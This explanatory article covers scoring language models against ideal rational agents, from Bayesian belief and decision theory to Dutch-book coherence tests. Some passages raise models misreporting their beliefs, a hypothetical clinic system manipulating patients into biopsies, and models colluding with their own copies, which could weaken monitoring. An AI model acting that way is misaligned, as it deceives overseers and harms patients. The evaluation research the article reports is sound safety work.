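# Measuring AI systems against ideal rational agents as a test of alignment

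## What it means to score an AI against an ideal agent

One way to evaluate an AI system is to compare its behavior with that of an ideal agent, a theoretical decision-maker that exactly meets a stated standard of rational belief, choice or play. No real agent meets such a standard in every case, but for a well-posed problem an evaluator can often calculate the ideal agent's answer, give the AI system the same problem, and report the system's distance from the ideal as a number.

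Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The method suits them because theory determines which answers are correct. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that an evaluator can generate betting and budgeting problems in bulk and check a model's replies for consistency without human graders or labelled data. Researchers disagree about whether a large gap between a model and the ideal agent is bad for safety.

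The ideals in common use are Bayesian belief, choice by expected utility, and equilibrium play in games.

### Belief: the positive test

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. A belief is Bayes-optimal when it equals the posterior the rule gives for a stated prior and the evidence.

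The usual teaching example is a medical test. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) uses breast cancer screening. In a certain region, 1% of women have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 9% of women without cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

It helps to picture 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and nine of those ten test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 test positive too. That makes 98 positive results, nine of them correct, and 9/98 is 9.2%. In probabilities the calculation runs:

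posterior = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

= (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09)

= 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

So the ideal agent raises its probability of cancer from 1% to about 9%, but cancer is still unlikely. Trained people often get this wrong. When Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists the question at the start of a course, 60% answered between 80% and 90%, and another 19% answered 1%.

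Now suppose a language model answers 50%. It is 41 percentage points from the ideal.

### Choice: the umbrella

What an agent should do depends on what it cares about as well as what it believes. Decision theorists represent what it cares about with utility, a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. The ideal agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

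The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, staying dry with free hands has utility 10, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the ideal walker takes the umbrella.

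If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. An evaluator who knows only how a system ranks outcomes therefore cannot tell which choice was the mistake. The evaluator has to assume the utilities or infer them from other choices.

An agent with a less accurate belief can also make the better choice. With the original utilities, taking the umbrella is right whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. A walker who estimates the chance at 90% is 30 points off but chooses correctly, while one who estimates it at 45% is only 15 points off but chooses wrongly.

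### Play: the three bridges

In a game, the best action depends on what the other players do. A strategy is a full plan for playing, which may include random choices. A best reply is a strategy that does as well as possible against the other players' strategies. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is a best reply to the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a fugitive who must cross one of three bridges while a hunter waits at one of them, neither knowing the other's choice. In the encyclopedia's version, two of the bridges have dangers of their own, rocks and cobras. Without those dangers, if both choose a bridge at random with equal chances, the fugitive escapes two times in three. This is the equilibrium because neither can improve on that result by changing plan alone.

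Suppose the fugitive instead favours one bridge and uses it half the time. The hunter's best reply is always to wait there, which succeeds half the time, compared with a third under equilibrium play. The difference, one sixth, is the fugitive's exploitability, which is how much more than the equilibrium value an opponent can win by playing the best reply. Exploitability serves as a distance from the ideal, much as the 41 points did for belief, but it measures only what the fugitive risks. A hunter who never notices the pattern won't gain the extra sixth.

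An ideal player needs beliefs about the opponent and utilities for the outcomes before it can find a best reply. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) recounts a classical result by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer: players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and play exact best replies to those beliefs eventually reach equilibrium behaviour. Language models do not reliably maximise expected utility, so they cannot be assumed to play exact best replies. A poor score in a game may therefore come from a poor belief, a failure to act well on a good belief, or both.

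### What a 41-point gap leaves out

The 41 points measure the size of one error on one question, in a unit that is useful for comparing models. But ranking answers by their distance from the ideal can mislead. The gynaecologists who answered 1% were only 8 points from the ideal, far closer than the model that answered 50%, even though they gave the test result no weight.

A distance from the ideal means little until one knows what a very crude strategy would have scored. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested language models in games with hidden information and compared their stated beliefs with the posterior that equilibrium play implies. The measure was total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the gap between the two probabilities, so 41 points would be 0.41. In one set of runs, the models' stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 from the posterior. That was better than a program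 that called every possibility equally likely, which scored about 0.35. But on average every configuration did worse than a program that never updated its starting belief, which scored 0.17 to 0.23.

The number also doesn't show why the model made the error. An answer of 50% doesn't fit the most obvious explanation, base-rate neglect, which is the habit of ignoring the prior. *CogBias* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which GPT-4 showed this habit about as often as people do, but a model that ignored the 1% altogether, and treated cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand, would answer 91%. The model may instead have made an arithmetic mistake, or answered "fifty-fifty" to mean that it did not know. It may also have reasoned correctly from a different prior. A positive result is ten times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without, so a model that started from 9%, perhaps because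 it assumed the woman had symptoms, would reach 50% by using Bayes' rule correctly.

The wording of the question also affects the score. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 medical students one problem stated in percentages and another stated in counts of people. Before any training, 36% solved the problem in percentages and 68% solved the one in counts. These were different problems, so the format may not explain the whole difference, but many earlier studies found a difference in the same direction, and *CogBias* cites a similar effect in language models. Some of any measured distance between a model and the ideal agent comes from elicitation, the way evaluators put questions to the model.

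The model also may not believe its answer. The 50% it wrote may have little to do with how it would act. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four medical diagnosis tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same patient description and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

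If a model's stated probability summed up everything it had gathered about a patient, also knowing its decision should not help predict whether the patient was ill. In a statistical test, the decision carried information that the stated probability lacked in all sixteen pairings of a model with a task. Adding the decision cut prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout, a smaller open model, and by about 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated system could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass the test.

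### Accuracy, coherence and alignment

A single score can combine properties that an evaluator needs to keep separate, such as accuracy and coherence. Beliefs are accurate when they match the world, as when an agent believes that about 9% of the women who test positive have cancer, and about 9% do. Beliefs or choices are coherent when they follow the consistency rules of a theory of rationality, and an agent can be coherent and still be wrong about nearly everything. For example, someone who every day gives a 50% chance of rain in the desert and a 50% chance of no rain is coherent but inaccurate.

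Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys someone apples, wrongly believing that they prefer apples to oranges, is still aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear what it means for a machine to "try" to do something.

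A belief test can measure accuracy or coherence, depending on where the evaluator gets the prior. The screening question supplies the 1% prior, so a wrong answer there is an error of accuracy, given the facts supplied. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) instead got the prior from the models being tested. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025, that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. They asked each model for its own prior and its estimates of how often doctors and nurses operate, then applied Bayes' rule to those numbers. The models' stated posteriors came close to the results. This is equally good evidence of coherence whether or not the models' figures for hospitals were accurate.

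The same experiments show how little we may learn about values from a good Bayesian score. Vitali and Banaji also described a person who had made the same statistical judgement, and the models condemned that person more strongly than human subjects do. Condemning the person breaks no rule of probability. The statistics conflicted with a fairness norm, and distance from Bayes' rule doesn't show whether people would want an AI system to follow the statistics or the norm.

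A coherent system can be misaligned, and a well-meaning one incoherent:

- A clinic's system holds exact Bayesian beliefs and always maximises expected utility, but its utility counts biopsies billed. It recommends a biopsy to every woman it can persuade.
- Another system is trying only to help patients. It tells a woman that her chance of having cancer is 9% and her chance of not having it is 70%.

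The billing system would score a distance of zero on the screening question and on any test of whether its choices are consistent. The helpful system would fail a consistency test because its two probabilities add up to 79%. If it sold bets at those prices, a customer could pay 79 cents for a pair certain to return a dollar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. A safety evaluator cares about both. Andrews, who wants to build evaluations on this theory, writes that a model passing every test behaves as though it had some prior and some utility function, but both "could be terrible".

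### Two safety readings of the same score

On one view, departures from the ideal are a hazard. A system with inconsistent probabilities will sometimes give bad advice, and anyone who finds the inconsistency can exploit it. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper took this view in 2025. According to Andrews, they showed that incoherent probabilities and circular preferences leave language models open to bets and trades they are sure to lose.

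On the opposite reading, a closer match to the ideal is a danger, because an agent that updates correctly and wastes no effort on conflicting choices is good at getting what it pursues, even if it pursues the wrong thing. Mazeika and colleagues raised this worry in 2025, after finding that larger models came closer to satisfying the rules of expected utility and sometimes showed goals that people would not endorse. Later tests, which Andrews also cites, still found considerable incoherence, so the finding is in dispute. The worry draws on the coherence arguments, according to which capable agents will tend towards maximising expected utility because departing from it leaves them worse off. The opposing "hot mess" hypothesis is that more intelligent systems behave less coherently.

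The disagreement matters in practice because Andrews proposes penalising incoherence during training. That would fix the problem for someone worried about manipulation, but it might make matters worse for someone worried about the billing system, unless the evaluator can separately find out what the system is trying to achieve.

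## Choosing the ideal and the measure of distance

An evaluator has to pick an ideal agent before scoring anything, and the options differ mostly in how much the evaluator must know or assume.

The most demanding option is to use a problem whose exact optimum the evaluator can calculate. The screening question is an example, because it gives the prior, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Such problems tend to be artificial, since real problems rarely have an agreed prior.

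Alternatively, the evaluator can assign payoffs and work out which choice has the highest expected utility, or which strategy belongs to an equilibrium. But the system's preferences may not match those payoffs. If a model gives away money in a game scored in dollars, the cause may be a miscalculation or a preference for generosity. *Rationality Report Cards* (2024), a set of slides on testing language models with economics problems, deals with this by keeping to questions where the rational answer is well defined. In more ambiguous settings, the test instructs the model to behave in a particular way, such as playing a Nash equilibrium strategy. This makes scoring easy, but it measures whether the model can find an equilibrium strategy when instructed to, and the model may play differently without the instruction.

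The least demanding ideal requires only that a model's answers agree with each other. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this kind called ACCoRD. For example, if one copy of a model gives a probability for A and another copy gives a probability for both A and B, the second number must not be higher than the first, whatever A and B are. ACCoRD has nearly 14,000 model-written constraints on probabilities and preferences, and the researchers checked and approved 567 of them. They treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust the model's reasoning on those questions.

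### Tests with no answer key

A model might satisfy every consistency rule the evaluator thought of but break one the evaluator missed. Andrews addresses this worry using representation theorems, which are results in decision theory of the form "behaviour obeys these axioms if and only if some objective explains it". The axioms are consistency rules, and the objective is a set of probabilities, a utility function, or both.

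One half of such a theorem is unsurprising, since an agent that has a single set of probabilities will obey the axioms. The converse is more useful for testing. If the answers obey all the axioms, some objective explains them, so no further test of the same answers could show them to be irrational by that standard. An ordinary benchmark that checks a few selected rules can't guarantee this.

For probabilities, the theorem comes from Bruno de Finetti. A set of stated probabilities fits a single probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets at those probabilities on which the agent loses whatever happens. To check this, an evaluator needs the model's numbers and the logical relations between the events, but not the outcomes. Evaluators know those relations because they wrote the events, for example "rain in Boston" and "rain in Boston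 but not in New York". Andrews describes similar theorems by Afriat for spending choices, and by Echenique and Saito for investment choices that depend on both beliefs and utilities. The theorems Andrews picks work with a finite set of answers, whereas older ones required preferences over every conceivable pair of options, which no evaluator could collect.

The guarantee covers only the answers collected, so a model that passes on fifty questions may fail on the fifty-first. An evaluator also has to decide which answers should agree. A language model can play many roles, and it isn't clear that its probabilities as a weather forecaster should match its probabilities as a novelist. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions. But Andrews counts it as a violation if a model gives different answers to the same problem phrased in two ways.

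Passing these tests doesn't show which objective a model pursues, and several utility functions may explain the same choices equally well. The clinic system that counts biopsies billed would pass, which is why Andrews offers the tests as a complement to other evaluations.

A test that uses axioms instead of an answer key still depends on a judgement about what good behaviour is, because someone has to choose the axioms. The usual axioms of expected utility rule out ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known risks to unknown ones. Andrews notes that some people might want this tendency in a system facing real uncertainty, and weaker axioms permit it. A medical model that avoids a treatment because nobody knows its risks could therefore fail a test based on the usual axioms but pass one based on the weaker axioms.

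### When theory gives more than one ideal

Several agents may satisfy the type of ideal an evaluator has chosen. With beliefs, this is usually because the agents can have different priors, as with the model that assumed the woman had symptoms. With games, it can be because there are several equilibria. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. They are also in equilibrium if each tosses a coin to choose a side, although they then crash half the time. The evaluator has to specify one of these equilibria before measuring a system's distance from it.

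Theories of rational choice disagree about what an ideal agent would choose. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or both boxes. A highly reliable predictor has already guessed your choice, and put the million in box B only if it guessed that you would take box B alone.

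Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about its prospects. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who takes only box B can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while someone who takes both can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. So the evidential theorist takes only box B. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. The $1,000,000 is already in box B or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so the causal theorist takes both.

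Philosophers haven't settled this. Taking both boxes was the most popular answer in a 2020 survey, favoured by about 39% of respondents. Oesterheld and Conitzer set out the complaint that followers of causal theory tend to leave with less money. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that an evidential theorist who deliberates properly can come to agree with the causal one. Both theories are harder to apply when an agent acts repeatedly, as AI agents do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) found one natural way to extend causal theory to sequences of actions, but two ways to extend evidential theory.

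In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset, now called DTBench, of questions about problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's decision is evidence about how similar agents, such as its own copies, behave. To handle disagreement about which decision theory is right, the benchmark separates 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, from 130 attitude questions. A capability question might be about what causal decision theory would recommend in a given case, while the attitude questions are about what the agent should do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, leaves the attitude questions out of its scores because they have no objectively correct answers. Random guessing gets 40% on the capability questions. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, gets 98%, according to Cooper and colleagues.

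The 2024 work found that models with better scores on the capability questions also leaned more towards evidential theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same finding for newer models, and also that both the scores and the leaning rise when a model does more computation per question. An evaluator would therefore have judged the more capable models to be less rational if the chosen ideal was causal theory, but more rational if it was evidential theory.

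Perhaps neither description is right. Under functional decision theory, a more recent proposal, an agent chooses the output that would have the best results if its decision procedure gave that output everywhere the procedure is used. This theory agrees with evidential theory about Newcomb's problem but not about some other problems. In 102 transcripts, Claude Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that functional and evidential theory agreed, and it always followed them. In the other 12 it concluded that they differed, and it followed functional theory in 10. Twelve cases is a small sample, and Anthropic had no expert labels to confirm that the model had applied functional theory correctly.

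Researchers can also easily misjudge which ideal a model is following. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, put Newcomb's problem to seven models, and all of them took one box. When the large prize shrank from $1,000,000 to $1,001, two switched to taking both. The post treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle. But with the smaller prize and a 99% reliable predictor, evidential decision theory gives an expected value of about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both. A consistent evidential theorist would switch too, unless the predictor was right more than 99.95% of the time.

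Anthropic argues that a model's leaning between decision theories matters for safety. Models that lean towards evidential decision theory might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

Training can change which decision theory a model leans towards. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note from 2026, describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, played a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because a copy will probably make the same choice.

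The researchers graded each attempt by how well it would have done against other attempts from the same batch, and reinforced those that beat the batch's average. Attempts that defected always scored at or above that average and those that cooperated at or below it, so defection spread. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from purely evidential to purely causal, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers designed the training to make this effect easy to observe, so the size of the shift is little evidence of what ordinary training would do.

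### An exact optimum, and how choosing the questions moved it

An evaluator can avoid many of these disputes by building the problem from scratch. Ozelim and Zenil (2026) did this in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, using a toy computer that has only five instructions and reads and writes strings of 0s and 1s. They ran every valid program of up to 13 instructions, about 86 million, and recorded the outputs. Their prior gives shorter programs more weight.

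The ideal agent starts from this prior, discards every program that conflicts with the examples it has seen, and averages the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. Suppose, to simplify, that each extra instruction halves a program's weight, and that only two programs fit the examples. One has four instructions and predicts a 1, and the other has six and predicts a 0. The first has four times the weight of the second, so the ideal agent gives 1 a probability of 80%.

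In some tasks, Ozelim and Zenil gave a language model inputs and outputs from a hidden program and asked for the output on a new input. In others, they revealed an output one symbol at a time, and the model had to predict whether the next symbol would be 0, 1 or the end of the string. They scored the model's probabilities on a scale from 0, for the worst possible predictor, to 1, for a perfect match with the ideal agent. A predictor that gives 0, 1 and "end" equal probability at every step scored exactly one half.

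The researchers tested 105 set-ups, some of them the same model in compressed versions or on different servers. Of the 81 that exposed their probabilities, 78 scored below 0.5 on that measure. Many of these models still answered well. GPT-5.6 Sol got 86% of its final answers right but scored 0.33 for its probabilities, and across models the researchers found no significant correlation between accuracy and probability score. The models also learned less steadily than the ideal agent. As they saw more examples, they lost about one correct answer for every two they gained, while the ideal agent lost one for every nine and always recovered.

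Ozelim and Zenil say the results don't show that the models reason worse than a predictor that barely reasons at all, partly because of how they chose the test items. They used quotas so that long, complicated outputs, which are rare under the prior, appeared as often as short, simple ones. Every output in the prediction tasks had at least three symbols, but the ideal agent's prior didn't account for this. After two symbols, it gave an average probability of 82% that the string was over, so models lost marks for correctly expecting it to continue. On the test strings, the ideal agent predicted worse than the simple predictor and worse than 39 of the 80 set-ups.

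Choosing the questions had changed the optimum. The same thing happens with the screening question if an evaluator tidies up the sample. Suppose the test set contains equal numbers of women with and without cancer, a common way to balance a benchmark. Among those women, the chance of cancer after a positive result is

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.09) ≈ 0.91

A model that answers 9%, which is correct for the region, is now far from optimal for the test set. The model that answered 50% is still 41 points off, but its answer is now too low instead of too high. In general, the right prior for a selected test is each item's original prior probability multiplied by its chance of selection, with the results rescaled to add up to one.

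As a partial correction, Ozelim and Zenil ignored predictions about when strings end and scored only the 0s and 1s. The main result held, with 69 of 80 set-ups still further from the ideal than the simple predictor. The ranking of models did not, and the study's comparisons between larger and smaller models depend mostly on predictions about endings. The prompt also told the models that a fixed program had produced the strings without describing the toy computer or the prior, so a model could have updated perfectly from different assumptions about programs. The researchers propose repeating the test with those details disclosed.

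### When stopping early is optimal

All these ideals ignore the time and computation that thinking requires. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would run out of time and lose. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that accounts for these limits. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best on average in its environment, out of all the programs its machine can run. The standard applies to the program as a whole, so a single imperfect action does not necessarily count as a fault.

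In one case they treat, an agent has several decision procedures to choose from, and each second of delay has a fixed cost. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program runs the single procedure with the highest value after subtracting the cost of its time. Suppose each second costs 2 points:

| Procedure | Expected value of its decision | Time | Value after time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 70 | 2 seconds | 66 |
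| Careful check | 90 | 5 seconds | 80 |
| Full calculation | 100 | 20 seconds | 60 |

The full calculation gives the answer that an agent with no limits would give, but it is the worst of the three choices. Compared with the careful check, it gains 10 points but loses 30 for the extra time. A test that scored only the final decision would put the careful agent 10 points from the ideal, even though that agent did exactly what it should. If each second took off half a point instead, the full calculation would score higher than the careful check, 90 to 87.5.

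An agent's limits can also change which strategies are in equilibrium. When two agents with unlimited reasoning play a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that simple machines with limited memory have an essentially cooperative equilibrium. An evaluator who counts every cooperative move as an error may be judging a limited agent by a standard meant for unlimited ones.

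Bounded optimality is hard to apply to a language model. The evaluator has to state how much weight to give the time and computation a decision takes, and know what else the model's machinery could have done. Without those facts, almost any mistake could be excused as a sensible way to save time or computation. Russell and Subramanian could prove their results only for simple machines, and they admit that they cannot identify the best chess program for a small personal computer.

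### What each measure of distance hides

Having chosen an ideal, the evaluator still has to choose a unit. Four measures are common:

| Measure | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Expected utility lost by not choosing as the ideal agent would | Wrong beliefs that happen to lead to the right choice |
| Divergence | The gap between the system's probabilities and the ideal agent's | Whether the gap affects any decision |
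| Guaranteed betting loss | The largest sure profit a bettor could make from the stated probabilities, per unit staked | Whether the probabilities are accurate |
| Exploitability | How much more than the equilibrium value a best-replying opponent could win | Results against the opponents the system really meets |

Divergence and regret can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Of the two walkers who misjudged the chance of rain, the one who said 90% has the larger divergence but no regret, while the one who said 45% has a regret of one unit of expected utility.

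Guaranteed betting loss is the only one of the four measures that an evaluator can calculate without a correct answer, assigned payoffs or an equilibrium, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A model that gives a woman with a positive test a 50% chance of having cancer and a 50% chance of not having it scores zero, the best possible result. The system that gave 9% and 70% scores worse, even though 9% is the correct chance that she has cancer.

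A fugitive who picks among the three bridges at random has zero exploitability. But if the hunter always waits at the first bridge, this fugitive is caught a third of the time, while one who avoids that bridge always escapes. A player with low exploitability is safe against the worst-case opponent but can still miss every opportunity a weak opponent offers.

Divergence scores can also improve when a model's answers get worse. When Ozelim and Zenil changed the format of their prompts, the new format broke the answers of four models, and accuracy fell from 26–46% to 11% or less. Those models' scores for matching the ideal agent nevertheless rose. Their probabilities had become nearly uniform, and on this test a uniform guess was closer to the ideal than the models' probabilities had been under the original format.

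## Testing whether stated probabilities fit together

To test whether a model's probabilities are coherent, an evaluator can write a list of events whose logical relations are certain and ask the model for the probability of each event in a separate session. The evaluator then calculates how much a bettor could be sure of winning at odds set by those probabilities. The sessions are separate because a model that could see its earlier answers might adjust the later ones to match. Separate sessions also resemble ordinary use, since different people ask related questions in different conversations.

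### Calculating the sure profit

The calculation relies on de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are coherent if and only if they allow no Dutch book. If the probabilities all come from one distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so no bet can win in every outcome. Conversely, the coherent lists of probabilities form a convex set (one without dents), so a flat boundary can separate them from any incoherent list. The direction at right angles to that boundary gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

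Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a score. They first list every outcome that the events can distinguish. Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor who stakes bᵢ on event i then gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in outcome j. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The score is

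L(p) = max over stakes b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

The part in brackets is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the bettor chooses the stakes that make it as large as possible. Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor who had found a Dutch book could increase the profit indefinitely by betting more. Linear programming, a standard method for finding a maximum under linear constraints, finds the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee whatever the outcome.

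In Andrews and Sarkar's worked example, the events concern a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. Those add up to 0.7833, but for a return anywhere between −1 and 1 the model gave 0.8167. The bettor stakes one third on each of the two narrow ranges and one third against the wide one:

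| Return | Bet on −1 to 0 | Bet on 0 to 1 | Bet against −1 to 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +0.2000 | −0.1278 | −0.0611 | +0.011 |
| Between 0 and 1 | −0.1333 | +0.2056 | −0.0611 | +0.011 |
| Anywhere else | −0.1333 | −0.1278 | +0.2722 | +0.011 |

Andrews and Sarkar show that the score also equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the list coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one answer. Here, raising the two narrow probabilities by 1.1 percentage points each and lowering the wide one by 1.1 points would make them coherent.

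The calculation is quick for a short list of events, but the number of outcomes can double with each event added. As Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Evaluators therefore use small sets of events they design themselves, or check a few selected rules on a larger set.

### Fifteen models on one day's returns

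Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, for 100 stock-days in total. They showed each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. Four ranges of return can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked about each event in a separate session. Across 15 models and many variations, they collected 365,100 answers.

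GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent. Its average sure profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, and the profit was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. These amounts are small, but they exceed the 0.00005 that rounding to four decimal places could explain. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199. On a typical stock-day, at least one of its answers would have had to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

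Accuracy varied much less than this hundredfold range. The researchers measured it by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models' scores ran from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. Some of the models may have seen the period's stock prices in training, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

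Accuracy varies little between the models, partly because nobody predicts daily stock returns well. This makes the coherence score useful for telling models apart. It separated 101 of the 105 possible pairs with statistical confidence, while the Brier score separated 32. But a large difference in coherence may correspond to a very small difference in accuracy.

The stated probabilities were less coherent when questions linked events. When the researchers added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, the bettor's guaranteed profit rose. Adding questions can never lower this profit, because the bettor can ignore the new ones, so the researchers also compared question sets of equal size. The sets with tighter logical links still produced more incoherence.

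Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on a different kind of link, in which the model has to infer an unstated fact. In one problem, several news sources with different track records disagree about whether a textile plant will close. On the evidence given, one of the sources has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that source is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must be the weighted average:

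0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer with the average implied by its other answers. The direct and implied probabilities differed by less than 2 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On the study's own scale, the gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was more than four times GPT-6.1 Sol's. Longer reasoning didn't explain the differences. GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned for about 400 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third.

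### How much depends on the asking

Andrews and Sarkar also changed how they put the questions to GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the 14 events the same:

| Change | Effect on the sure profit |
|---|---|
| Add a count of how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Prescribe a procedure: count past returns, then apply judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
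| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average five answers to each question | Slightly lower |

The count may have helped because it gave every session the same starting figures. The prescribed procedure produced similar figures but then required each session to apply its own judgement to them. News can justify changing a forecast, but the revised forecasts should still add up. The next section covers how models respond to evidence.

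Most of the irrelevant notes tested also made the answers less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. One note was that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, and another was that their phone battery was at 70%. One of the most damaging was that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. This could pull every answer towards 70%, which would raise the probability of an event and of its opposite at the same time.

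These experiments tested only the model that was initially the most coherent, on one kind of question, so other models may react differently. Still, they show that a coherence score depends on both the model and how it is asked.

The results also depend on how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a passage and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The sums were off by 0.29 on average when the researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and by 0.12 when they asked it to write its probabilities as numbers. The next-word sums tended to fall below 1, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The written probabilities tended to add up to slightly more than 1.

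Li and colleagues also point out that a model can seem coherent just because it is confident. If a model gives 99% to a statement and 3% to its negation, the sum is only two points over 100%, because answers near the ends of the scale leave little room for a gap. A fair comparison needs questions on which the models are about equally confident.

Some inconsistency is noise. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings to separate gaps that changed with the wording from gaps that persisted. Two models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of the inconsistency, but a good part of Gemini's persisted across wordings. These estimates are rough because they come from 83 cases. Noise was a minor factor for GPT-OSS-120B, since 95% of its answers were identical on all five attempts.

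### Checking answers that nobody can verify

Coherence tests interest safety researchers because they might still work when an AI system knows more than the people overseeing it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes them for this purpose. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, an overseer can tell that at least one of the probabilities is wrong without knowing how good Argentina is, because a team must survive the group stage to win.

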